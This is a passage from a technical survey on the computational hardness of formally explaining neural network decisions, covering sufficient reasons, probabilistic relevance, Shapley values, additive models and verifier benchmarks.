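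The same argument works for any formula. A set of at most k features can't include extra variables from all k + 1 copies, so in at least one copy it fixes only core variables. Those variables must make that copy true by themselves, so they solve the original problem. Conversely, if k parts of the core are enough to make the formula true, they are enough to make every copy true. The new formula is no longer an OR of ANDs, but it can still be translated using Lemma 13, which works for any Boolean circuit.

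### Interactions between features

Perceptrons avoid the search because each feature contributes to the sum separately. At (1, 1, 0), the sum x1 + x2 − 2x3 is 2, and Φ outputs 1 as long as the sum is at least 0. Letting x1 or x2 vary can lower the sum by 1 each, and letting x3 vary can lower it by 2. To find a smallest sufficient reason, one fixes the features that can lower the sum the most, until the rest can lower it by at most 2 in total. Here, fixing x3 is enough, since x1 and x2 together can lower the sum by only 2.

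The method still works for neural additive models, which pass each feature through its own small network and add up the results. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, report that one can find the smallest sufficient reasons for such a model with a number of verification queries proportional to the number of features. They also prove that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard again if each small network can read several features, even if the number of features per network is limited to some constant.

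They conclude that the search needs exponentially many verification queries in the worst case. The usual assumptions about complexity classes support only the weaker claim that a polynomial number is not enough. Still, nobody knows a general method that avoids an exponential search.

Explaining an output can be hard even when each hidden neuron reads only two features, as in the networks built from graphs in the reduction from Vertex Cover. Each hidden neuron computes relu(1 − xu − xv) for an edge between u and v, and the network outputs 1 only if all the hidden neurons are 0. When every input bit is 1, the output is 1. A set of fixed features is sufficient for this output exactly when it is a vertex cover, because if both ends of an edge were free, setting them to 0 would change the output. In the triangle network, for example, any two features are sufficient but no single feature is. Finding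 the smallest sufficient reason is therefore as hard as finding the smallest vertex cover, which is NP-hard.

Adolfi and colleagues used the proof techniques they had developed for subnetworks to tighten earlier results about input queries. Finding a smallest sufficient reason remains NP-hard for these networks, which have a single hidden layer. We can't prove more than NP-hardness with the graph networks, because it is easy to check whether a given set is a vertex cover. But checking a sufficient reason can be hard for other networks with one hidden layer. For example, we can build a network for a 3-SAT formula with one hidden neuron per clause, which detects whether that clause is violated. If an input makes the formula false, the network outputs 0, and the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when no assignment makes the formula true.

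### Settling for a high probability

A set of features that fixes the output on all completions but one is not a sufficient reason, so sufficient reasons can be very large. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore require only that the output usually stays the same. For a number δ between 0 and 1, a set S is δ-relevant for Φ and x if

P(Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y agrees with x on S) ≥ δ,

where y is a random input in which every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At (1, 1, 0), the empty set is δ-relevant for δ = 0.6, because Φ outputs 1 on 5/8 of all inputs. For δ = 0.7, one has to fix a feature, and x1 will do. For δ = 0.9, only x3 works as a single feature.

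This weaker requirement probably makes the search harder. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that for every δ with ½ ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set with at most k features exists is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems solvable in NP with a subroutine that answers PP questions in one step. The NP part comes from searching over sets, and the PP part from checking whether the share of completions with the right output reaches δ. When δ = 1, a single completion with the wrong output rules out a set, so no counting is necessary and the problem is again in Σ₂ᵖ. NP^PP contains all of Σ₂ᵖ by Toda's theorem, and probably much more.

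The proof reduces E-Maj-Sat to the search for δ-relevant sets. E-Maj-Sat is the problem of deciding whether the first k variables of a function can be set so that more than half of the assignments to the other variables make the function true. For Φ with k = 1, the answer is yes, because setting x1 = 1 makes Φ true in three quarters of the cases. Setting x1 = 0 leaves NOT x3, which is true in exactly half of the cases and so falls short of a majority.

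In E-Maj-Sat one chooses values for the first k variables, but in the search for a δ-relevant set the values come from x, and one can choose only which of them to fix. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore give each of the first k variables a twin. In the input to explain, the original is 0 and the twin is 1, so fixing the original is equivalent to choosing 0 and fixing the twin to choosing 1. They also add a random bit t, which flips the output half the time whenever an original and its twin disagree. The output in those cases is then true with probability exactly ½, so only the cases where every pair agrees can raise the overall probability above ½.

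For Φ, suppose we fix the twin of x1 at 1. With probability ½ the original is also 1, and the function is true with probability ¾. Otherwise the two disagree, and the function is true with probability ½. The average is 5/8, which is more than half. If we fix the original at 0 instead, both cases give ½, so the average is also ½. This matches the answers for x1 = 1 and x1 = 0.

Two more steps complete the reduction. One combines the function with extra random bits to change the threshold from "more than ½" to "at least δ". The other ensures that fixing anything except one member of each pair doesn't help. For example, it replaces each remaining variable with the XOR of three new ones, so fixing one or two of the three gives no information about their XOR. The transfer argument then extends the hardness to ReLU networks.

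Fixing more features can also make the output less certain. At (1, 0, 0), Φ outputs 1, and with nothing fixed it keeps this output with probability 5/8. Fixing x2 = 0 turns Φ into NOT x3 and lowers the probability to ½. So for δ = 0.6 the empty set is δ-relevant and {x2} is not. Sufficient reasons, by contrast, stay sufficient when one adds features. Because a set that isn't δ-relevant may contain a smaller one that is, dropping features one at a time isn't enough to find even a minimal δ-relevant set. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites a proof by Arenas and colleagues that finding minimal δ-relevant sets is NP-hard even for decision trees.

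The choice of δ is somewhat arbitrary, so Wäldchen and colleagues also study versions of the problem that ignore the borderline cases responsible for the PP part of the difficulty.

### One decision or the whole function

Each query so far explains a single decision. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares these queries with ones about the whole function. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every input when those features are fixed to that input's values.

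A global sufficient reason has to work for all inputs at once, but that doesn't necessarily make it harder to find. A set is a global sufficient reason exactly when it contains every feature that can ever change the output. If a feature outside the set changes the output on some input, the set isn't sufficient there. If no feature outside the set ever does, one can change them one after another and the output will stay the same. So there is only one minimal global sufficient reason, and it is also the smallest. For Φ it contains all three features, since each changes the output on some input.

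Bassan, Amir and Katz show that a single decision over n features can have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n minimal sufficient reasons. For example, if all 25 inputs to a majority function are 1, any 13 of them guarantee the output, so the decision has about 5.2 million minimal sufficient reasons, all the same size.

For networks, this difference makes the global query easier. To refute the claim that at most k features matter, it is enough to list k + 1 features and, for each of them, two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different outputs. The query is therefore in coNP, whereas for a single decision it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For perceptrons, the order is reversed:

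| Smallest sufficient reason | One decision | Whole function |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | P |
| Perceptrons | P | coNP-complete |
| ReLU networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Suppose a perceptron outputs 1 when 6x1 + 10x2 + 14x3 + x4 is at least 17. Then x4 matters only if the other terms can add up to exactly 16, and they can, because 6 + 10 = 16. If we raise the threshold to 19, the other terms would have to add up to 18, which is impossible, so x4 never matters. With many features, deciding whether some of the weights add up to a given number is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Explaining a single decision avoids this problem because the values of the features are known, so we can rank the features by how far changing each one could move the sum toward the opposite decision.

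Having many possible explanations doesn't by itself make the search hard. Majority on 25 bits can have millions of smallest sufficient reasons for a single decision, but finding one is easy because majority is a perceptron. For networks, global queries are not always easier than local ones. A feature is necessary for a decision if it belongs to every sufficient reason, which happens exactly when flipping that feature alone changes the output. Checking this for one input takes one additional evaluation of the network, but deciding whether a feature is necessary on every input is coNP-complete.

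Global sufficient reasons are also less informative. They must include every feature that makes a difference on even one of the 2ⁿ inputs, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* points out that they often contain nearly all the features. The paper therefore studies a weaker global version, which requires the probability in the definition of δ-relevance to be at least δ when averaged over all inputs.

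Fixing more features never lowers this average, though it can lower the probability for a single input. For example, fixing x2 lowers the probability for Φ at (1, 0, 0) but raises the average over all inputs from 0.531 to 0.5625. Because the average never falls, one can find a minimal set by dropping features one at a time. Bassan, Huang and Katz show that this takes polynomial time for decision trees. They show the same for any model, including neural networks, if the average and the probabilities are taken over a fixed dataset instead of all inputs. They also prove that the corresponding problem for a single decision remains NP-hard.

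The guarantee covers only the inputs in the dataset. If the features were independent random bits, fixing 20 of them would usually leave x as the only match in a dataset of 60,000 inputs. Those 20 features would then pass the test whatever the network does on inputs outside the dataset. Real features are correlated, so more inputs would match.

### Reasons without short proofs

Suppose the author of the rejected article doubts the editor's claim that its length and font size were enough to guarantee rejection. A single article with the same length and font size that the system accepts would refute the claim. If the claim is true, there may be no comparably short way to prove it.

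If NP and coNP are different, as most researchers believe, then for any proof method whose proofs can be checked in polynomial time, some true sufficient reasons have no proof of polynomial length. This follows because checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete. If every true sufficient reason had such a proof, the checking problem would be in NP. Every problem in coNP reduces to it, so all of coNP would be in NP too, and the two classes would be equal.

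Even someone with unlimited computing power who knew that a set of features was sufficient could not always convince another person with a short written proof. This obstacle is separate from the difficulty of finding an explanation. For minimum change, which asks whether changing at most k input bits would change the output, a "yes" always has a short proof, but a "no" may lack one for the same reason that a claim of sufficiency may.

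Many sufficient reasons have short proofs. In the Boolean circuit for Φ, x3 = 0 makes the NOT gate output 1, so the OR gate outputs 1 too. For a perceptron, computing the lowest sum that the free features allow is enough.

### Large networks with few inputs

In all these results, the size of a problem includes the size of the network. The networks in the reductions have at least one input bit for every vertex or variable, so the number of input bits grows with the problem. If a network has only a few input bits, one can answer all four queries by trying every combination of their values, however many neurons the network has.

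A network with 20 yes-or-no input features and a million weights has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible inputs. Evaluating all of them takes about 10¹² multiplications, a small job for a modern graphics processor. Once the outputs are stored, the weights are no longer needed. To find the smallest sufficient reason for an input x, one can look for the largest set of features that can be left free, checking sets from smallest to largest. A set can be left free if flipping all of its features in x keeps the output the same and every subset with one feature fewer can also be left free. This search takes about 20 million steps.

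A credit-scoring network with a dozen yes-or-no inputs can therefore be explained exactly, even if it has many layers. But each additional input doubles the work, so enumeration is infeasible for the 256-pixel images that Shi and colleagues used, even with a very small network.

The comparison between models also depends on how size is measured. Barceló and colleagues measure a decision diagram by its number of arrows and a network by its weights, so "polynomial time" allows far more steps for a large diagram than for a small network that computes the same function. Replacing a network with a decision diagram therefore makes counting easy only if the diagram stays small.

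## Do weaker explanations or simpler models avoid the hardness?

The hardness results apply to exact answers for arbitrary networks. Accepting a weaker explanation or using a simpler model sometimes makes a query much easier, but most of these concessions remove only one source of difficulty or give up a guarantee that made the explanation useful.

### Allowing an error in the probability

Wäldchen and colleagues study an easier version of the search for small δ-relevant sets, which are sets of features that keep the output the same with probability at least δ. Given a gap γ, an algorithm must answer "yes" if some set of at most k features is δ-relevant, and "no" if no such set is even (δ − γ)-relevant. In the remaining cases, it may give either answer.

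With the gap, random sampling is enough to check a given set. The test draws 2 ln 3/γ² random completions, rounded up, and accepts the set if the output stays the same on at least a fraction δ − γ/2 of them. A standard bound on averages of independent samples shows that the result is wrong with probability at most one third. For γ = 0.1, the test needs 220 completions, regardless of how many inputs the network has. About 2,800 completions reduce the probability of error to one in a million.

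For example, at the input (1, 1, 0), fixing x1 = 1 preserves the output of Φ = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3) with probability 0.75. For δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the test almost always rejects this set. For δ = 0.8 and the same γ, the probability lies inside the gap, and the test accepts about half the time.

The gap lowers the complexity of the search from NP^PP to NP^BPP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an error probability of at most one third. The NP part remains because there are still too many sets to check. For example, there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose 10 pixels out of 256.

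Sampling also bounds only the absolute error. If a network outputs 1 on just one of its 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, sampling will almost certainly estimate the share of such inputs as 0, which is accurate to many decimal places but misses that input. Barceló and colleagues show that for perceptrons, a polynomial-time algorithm can count completions to within any chosen percentage of the true number. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for networks, because it would have to distinguish a count of 0 from a count of 1 and would therefore solve satisfiability.

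### Allowing an error in the size

Finding a set close to the smallest size is also hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for functions of d inputs can guarantee a δ-relevant set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α > 0 and any δ below 1. With 1,000 inputs and α = 0.1, this factor is about 500. Returning all the inputs guarantees a factor of d, so in the worst case a polynomial-time algorithm can hardly improve on that unless P = NP. The result holds even with the probability gap.

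The proof turns a satisfiability problem into a choice between a very small set and a very large one. It replaces each variable in a formula F with an AND of q new bits, then adds a long list of extra bits. The output is 1 if F is true or all the extra bits are 1. The input to explain is all ones.

Fixing all q bits that encode a variable sets that variable to 1. Leaving them random makes it 0 with probability 1 − 2^(−q), so choosing which bits to fix is nearly the same as choosing an assignment for F. If some assignment makes F true, fixing a small set of bits is enough. If none does, only the extra bits can keep the output at 1, and one has to fix nearly all of them.

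Suppose q = 5 and there are 1,001 extra bits. If F is x1 AND (NOT x2), fixing the five bits behind x1 keeps the output at 1 with probability at least 31/32. If F is x1 AND (NOT x1), then for δ = 0.9 all 1,001 extra bits must be fixed, because leaving one free lowers the probability to ½. An algorithm that was always within a factor of 200 would return at most 1,000 features in the first case and at least 1,001 in the second, so the number of features would show whether F is satisfiable. The number of extra bits can be any polynomial, so the proof works for any factor of the form d^(1−α).

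For exact sufficient reasons, where δ = 1, the hardness of approximation is simpler to show. An algorithm that guarantees any approximation factor must return the empty set whenever the empty set is sufficient, and deciding whether it is sufficient is coNP-complete.

Wäldchen and colleagues stress that these are worst-case results and that people often solve NP-hard optimisation problems in practice. They conclude that anything better than a heuristic will need further restrictions on the problem.

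### Minimal instead of smallest

One can also settle for a minimal sufficient reason, from which no feature can be dropped. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to find one. The algorithm starts with all the features and tries dropping them one at a time. Each time, it calls a verifier, a program that proves whether the remaining features still fix the output. If they don't, the algorithm puts the feature back.

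The result depends on the order, as two runs on Φ at (1, 1, 0) show:

| Step | Order x3, x1, x2 | Order x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drop x3 | Drop x1 |
| 2 | Keep x1, because (0, 1, 1) gives 0 | Drop x2 |
| 3 | Keep x2, because (1, 0, 1) gives 0 | Keep x3, because (0, 0, 1) gives 0 |
| Result | {x1, x2} | {x3} |

One pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient reason never makes it insufficient. If the algorithm cannot drop a feature now, it cannot drop it later, when fewer other features are fixed.

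For n features, the algorithm calls the verifier n times, whereas finding a smallest sufficient reason may take exponentially many calls. Each check is fast for a decision tree, so a minimal reason is easy to find, though a smallest one is not. For a neural network, each call requires solving an NP-hard problem, and Bassan, Elboher and colleagues report that even n calls limit the method to relatively small networks.

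To make the calls easier, verifiers often let the free features vary only within a small distance ε of their original values. This also tends to give smaller explanations, since fewer completions can change the output. However, the explanations guarantee nothing about larger changes.

A minimal reason can be much larger than the smallest one. Consider x1 OR (x2 AND x3 AND … AND x100) when every bit is 1. If the algorithm tries to drop x1 first, it ends up with the other 99 features, but if it starts with any other feature, it ends up with x1 alone. The algorithm always finds a smallest reason if it first tries to drop every feature outside that reason, but nobody knows an efficient way to find such an order for an arbitrary network.

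### Considering only realistic inputs

A sufficient reason has to fix the output for every setting of the other features, including settings that never occur in practice. Amir and colleagues give the example of a decision tree that classifies images as "0" or "1". A set of pixels may fail to be a sufficient reason only because one could fill in the rest with parts of a cat. To exclude unrealistic images like this, one can add a detector π, a second model that outputs 1 on the inputs it classifies as realistic. A set of features is then sufficient if the original model gives the same output for every completion that π classifies as realistic.

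This can make explanations shorter. Suppose x1 and x2 always agree in practice, so π accepts only (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). At (1, 1, 0), x1 = 1 is now a sufficient reason for the output of Φ, because it implies x2 = 1.

But Amir and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of queries and under mild conditions, a query restricted to realistic inputs is at least as hard as the same query about the detector. They pair the detector with a classifier that is trivial to explain. Take any network g and an input x. Let the classifier f output 1 only on x, and let the detector π accept exactly the inputs on which g's output differs from g(x). Every input that π accepts then changes f's output too, so answering a question about f on realistic inputs answers the same question about g.

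The minimum-change problem for a decision tree takes polynomial time without a detector but becomes NP-complete when the detector is a network. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree goes from NP-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete. If the classifier is already a ReLU network, adding a detector doesn't change the complexity class, because the two models can be combined into a single network.

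Perceptrons can't be combined like this, and minimum change for a perceptron becomes NP-complete even when the detector is just another perceptron. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 when 6x1 + 10x2 + 14x3 is at least 16, and the detector accepts an input as realistic when the same sum is at most 16. Starting from (0, 0, 0), a realistic input can change the output only if some of the weights add up to exactly 16, as 6 and 10 do. With many weights, deciding whether such a combination exists is again the subset-sum problem.

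Restricting the inputs can also make it harder to explain the whole function. When every combination of values is possible, there is only one minimal global sufficient reason, and deciding whether it has at most k features is coNP-complete. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete when a Boolean circuit specifies which combinations can occur. There can then be several minimal sets, so an algorithm must choose between sets as well as check them. On the four realistic inputs above, for example, both {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} determine Φ, and neither contains the other.

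If the realistic inputs are few enough to list, checking a set is easy. Simas notes that an efficient algorithm can also find a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest. The guarantee covers only the listed inputs. Simas tested a decision tree that classifies digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks determined its predictions on all 510 distinct test inputs, but 15 were needed for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations.

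### Looking only for short explanations

Vertex Cover is hard in general but has an algorithm that is fast when the cover size k is small. A similar algorithm for explanations would be enough when the explanations are short. Such problems are called fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that an algorithm solves them in time f(k) · nᶜ, where f is any computable function and c is a constant. Trying all sets of k features doesn't meet this bound, because it takes about nᵏ steps and the exponent grows with k. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, nᵏ is 10³⁰, while 2ᵏ · n is about a million.

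For networks, a small k probably isn't enough, since minimum change stays hard even with 6 layers. The gap between 6 and 36 layers is one case of a general result by Barceló and colleagues. If the W(Maj) classes all differ and the weights have few digits, minimum change is strictly harder for networks with 9t + 27 layers than for networks with 3t + 3, for every t ≥ 1. For large t, the deeper network has about three times as many layers. The result doesn't give a fast algorithm for the shallower networks.

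*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) looks for helpful parameters in simpler models, such as decision trees, decision sets and ensembles of them. A decision set is a list of if-then rules with a default output. Φ, for instance, is the decision set "1 if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1; 1 if x3 = 0; otherwise 0". Ordyniak and colleagues prove that even for decision sets, minimum change is W[2]-hard when k is the only parameter, so it is probably not fixed-parameter tractable in k alone. The class W[2] is defined much like the W(Maj) classes, but with AND, OR and NOT gates.

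*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024), a shorter version of the paper, states that the query becomes fixed-parameter tractable when the rules are short as well. Short rules help because they limit the number of branches in a simple search. At (1, 1, 0), both rules for Φ apply. To change the output, the search must flip x3 to break the rule x3 = 0. The other rule still applies, so the search must also flip x1 or x2. Each step breaks one rule, and a rule with at most s conditions can be broken in at most s ways. The search therefore has at most sᵏ branches, or 243 for rules with three conditions and up to five flips. The 2ᵏ algorithm for Vertex Cover works the same way, with two choices for each edge.

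Ordyniak and colleagues also have a more general method, which first translates a model into a Boolean circuit. They prove that many explanation queries are fixed-parameter tractable for circuits with simple wiring, as measured by rank-width. Extra majority gates let the method handle ensembles. For a decision list, which is a set of rules in a fixed order, the 2024 version bounds the rank-width by 3 · 2³ʳ, where r is the number of rules. With five rules, this bound is already about 98,000. The theorem shows that the queries are tractable in principle when there are few rules, but the bound is far too large to guarantee a practical algorithm.

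### Scores for individual features

Instead of choosing a set of features, one can give each feature a score. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory. Let v(S) be the probability that the model outputs 1 when the features in S have their values from x and the rest are random. If one reveals the features of x one at a time, the Shapley value of a feature is the average change in v when it is revealed, taken over all orders:

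φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), summed over all sets S without feature i.

For Φ at (1, 1, 0), v is 5/8 for the empty set, 3/4 for {x1} and for {x2}, and 1 for every other set. These values give x1 and x2 a score of 1/12 each and x3 a score of 5/24. The scores correctly rank x3 highest, but they don't show that x3 is sufficient by itself, or that x1 and x2 are sufficient together.

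Computing these Shapley values exactly is #P-hard in general, because an efficient method would also let us count satisfying inputs efficiently. In every order, the changes start at v(∅) and end at Φ(x), so the scores add up to Φ(x) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the share of inputs on which Φ outputs 1. Here the scores add up to 3/8 and Φ(1, 1, 0) = 1, so v(∅) = 1 − 3/8 = 5/8, which means that five of the eight inputs satisfy Φ.

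Shapley values are easier to estimate than to compute exactly. One can choose a random order and random values for the hidden features, measure how much the output changes when a feature is revealed, and average over many trials. This works for every network and gives a small absolute error. Wäldchen and colleagues contrast Shapley values, which have efficient approximations in some cases, with small δ-relevant sets, which have none unless P = NP.

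Exact Shapley values are also tractable for Boolean circuits that are deterministic and decomposable. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) cites a proof of this by Arenas and colleagues. In these circuits, as in sentential decision diagrams, the inputs of an AND gate share no variables, and at most one input of an OR gate is 1 at a time.

When the features are independent, these rules let one multiply probabilities at an AND gate and add them at an OR gate. A Shapley value also involves exponentially many sets S, but the weight in the formula depends only on the size of S, so it is enough to know the total of v over all the sets of each size.

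A polynomial in a new symbol t can keep track of these totals, with the coefficient of tʲ giving the total for sets of size j. Take the version of Φ that obeys both rules:

Φ = (NOT x3) OR (x3 AND x1 AND x2)

Consider the score of x3. The condition x1 contributes ½ + t, because it is true with probability ½ if x1 is hidden and with probability 1 if x1 is in S. The same holds for x2. If one side of the OR does not mention x1 or x2, that variable contributes 1 + t, since either case is acceptable. Multiplying at the AND and adding at the OR gives

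- with x3 random: ½(1 + t)² + ½(½ + t)² = 5/8 + (3/2)t + t²
- with x3 = 0: (1 + t)² = 1 + 2t + t²

The difference is 3/8 + ½t. The weights for sets of size 0 and 1 are 1/3 and 1/6, so the score of x3 is 1/8 + 1/12 = 5/24, as before. The polynomials have at most n + 1 coefficients, so the whole computation takes polynomial time.

Rewriting a circuit to satisfy the rules can make it exponentially larger, and other explanations can be hard to compute even for circuits that satisfy them. For example, decision trees satisfy the rules, but finding their smallest sufficient reasons is NP-complete.

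### Simpler networks

Restricting a network's weights does not help much. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues note that smallest sufficient reasons remain hard to find for binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. One reason is that threshold gates can compute AND, OR and NOT using only the weights 1 and −1, so networks of such gates can still compute everything that Boolean circuits can, provided connections can be left out.

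Restricting the connections helps more. Neural additive models add up the outputs fᵢ(xᵢ) of a separate small network for each feature and, for classification, apply a step function to the sum. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz compare these models with ordinary networks:

| Query | Additive, few values per feature | Additive, continuous features | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
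| Smallest sufficient reason | P | coNP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Minimum change | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Shapley values of the sum | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley values of the decision | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

If each feature has only a few possible values, running its small network on all of them shows how far the feature can lower or raise the sum. The method for perceptrons then works unchanged. If the features are bits, the model is a perceptron with weights fᵢ(1) − fᵢ(0), however large the networks are. It is easy to explain partly because it is limited in what it can compute. It cannot compute XOR, for example.

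With continuous features, even finding the lowest value of one small network can be hard, because a single number can encode many bits. But finding a smallest sufficient reason is easier than for ordinary networks. It takes polynomial time if each call to a subroutine for NP questions counts as one step, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems probably can't be solved that way. If the components are cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of simple polynomial pieces, the first four queries in the table take polynomial time even with continuous features.

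The last two rows of the table differ because of the step function. For the sum x1 + x2 − 2x3 at (1, 1, 0), each Shapley value is the feature's contribution minus its average contribution, which gives ½, ½ and 1. For the decision, the values are 1/12, 1/12 and 5/24, so x3's score is 2.5 times x1's instead of twice. Scores for the sum therefore can't replace scores for the decision. If each feature has few possible values and the model stores its numbers with low precision, computing the decision scores with running totals is tractable too. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz suggest rounding the inputs and weights for this reason, although the explanations then describe the rounded model.

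Additive models also make it clear which features to drop first. As with perceptrons, the features can be ranked by how far each could move the sum towards the opposite decision, and dropping those with the smallest effects first always leads to a smallest sufficient reason. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues use binary search to find where to stop, so 1,000 features take about ten calls to the verifier instead of 1,000.

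To rank the features, the algorithm makes separate calls for each feature's small network, and these can run in parallel. Each call narrows the possible range of one feature's effect, and the calls continue until the ranges for different features no longer overlap. Features with nearly equal effects need more calls because the algorithm must measure them more precisely to tell them apart.

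## What do exact methods achieve on trained networks?

A verifier is a program that either proves that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a region or finds an input that breaks the limits. Researchers can now use verifiers to compute minimal sufficient reasons for image classifiers with up to a few million parameters, which takes minutes to hours per image. The guarantees cover only very small changes to the image.

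### How a verifier answers one query

A ReLU network is linear once we know which hidden neurons are active, so a verifier could check every combination of active and inactive neurons. With 300 hidden neurons, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verifiers therefore use bounds first, and split a query into cases only where the bounds are too loose to settle it.

A single AND neuron is enough to show how this works. Let

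y = relu(x1 + x2 − 1) − x1,

where x1 and x2 can be anything between 0 and 1, and suppose the query is whether y can exceed 0. The crudest bound treats the two terms separately. The ReLU is at most 1 and x1 is at least 0, so y is at most 1, which doesn't settle the query.

Keeping track of the inputs gives a better bound. The sum z = x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and on that range relu(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, which equals (x1 + x2)/2. Subtracting x1 leaves (x2 − x1)/2, which is at most ½. This bound is closer but still above 0.

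The verifier then splits on the neuron. If the neuron is active, y = x2 − 1, and if it is inactive, y = −x1. Both are at most 0, so y never exceeds 0.

If the query had been whether y can exceed 0.6, the straight-line bound would have answered it without any split. In a large network, a verifier drops a case as soon as its bounds settle it, which avoids checking the smaller cases within it. This method is called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, computes straight-line bounds on a graphics processor and tightens them by gradient ascent, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

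The number of cases can still grow exponentially, but on a given network it may not. A neuron whose sum keeps the same sign throughout the region never needs a split, and small regions tend to have many such neurons. If one class scores far above the others, loose bounds are enough. If some input breaks the limits, finding it ends the query.

These advantages depend on the network's structure. One set of test problems in the competition comes from Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has fewer neurons with a constant sign. The answer to the query stays the same because it depends only on the function the network computes, but verifiers take longer to find it.

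### What verifiers can handle in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In July 2026, α,β-CROWN came first among thirteen tools. It settled 3,164 queries in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

The test networks vary widely in size. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have five inputs and 300 neurons each. The image classifier VGGNet-16 has 150,528 inputs and 138 million parameters, and the queries used to test it range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. The overall scores combine results for VGGNet-16 with those for much smaller networks, so they don't show how many of the VGGNet-16 queries the tools could settle.

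Another benchmark shows more clearly how often exact methods time out. Konstantin Kaulen tested six image classifiers on 10,000 images each, checking whether a small change to the pixels could change the class. With 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or 4.99 per cent. The sample is favourable because the networks were trained with a method designed to make such proofs easier. The two networks with the fewest timeouts (about 1.3 per cent) classified only 57 to 58 per cent of images correctly, while the one with the most (14.3 per cent) classified 85 per cent correctly.

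The competition also includes networks like those in hardness proofs. Edoardo Manino generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables and encoded each as a network with one hidden layer. Extra neurons rule out inputs that aren't bits, as in the modified triangle network. He knows which formulas are satisfiable, so he can use the networks to catch verifiers that give wrong answers.

Such tests are needed because a proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs with rounded numbers, so the verifier and the network can disagree close to a decision boundary. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

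### Sufficient reasons for images

In *VeriX* (2022), Wu, Wu and Barrett used a verifier to run the greedy search for a minimal sufficient reason. The search takes 784 queries for a 28-by-28-pixel image if each pixel is a feature. The explanation is sufficient if every proof the verifier gives is correct. For it to be minimal, the verifier must also find a proof whenever one exists. If the verifier times out, the search keeps a pixel it might have been able to drop, so the explanation may be longer than necessary but is still sufficient. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, a successor that produces smaller explanations in less time.

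Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, made the queries faster by shrinking the network. Suppose a neuron outputs between 0.95 and 1 for every input in the region, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies this value by 2. They can then delete the first neuron and add the range [1.9, 2] to the second neuron's bias. Doing this for many neurons gives a smaller network whose outputs are ranges. If the range for the predicted class lies above the ranges for all other classes, the original network must also predict that class. Any sufficient reason for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original.

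The reverse does not hold, because the deletions alone may make the ranges overlap. So when a query fails, the method looks for a counterexample and runs the original network on it. If the original's prediction changes, the pixel has to stay in the explanation. If it doesn't, the method restores some neurons and tries again. It starts with 10 per cent of the neurons and adds another 10 per cent each time, up to the full network.

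Bassan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The parameter counts below follow from the layer sizes they list, and the other results are averages.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400,000 | 4.2 million | 600,000 |
| Pixels | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Largest change to a free pixel (ε) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
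| Time per explanation, full network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Time per explanation, shrunken network | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time limit in a separate comparison | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Pixels left at the limit, full network | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Pixels left at the limit, shrunken network | 204 | 308 | 231 |

Both methods reach the same explanation if they run to the end. Using the shrunken networks cuts the running time by 41 per cent on MNIST, 36 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 56 per cent on GTSRB, but explaining a traffic sign still takes almost three hours. The explanations at the time limit still contain about a quarter of the pixels.

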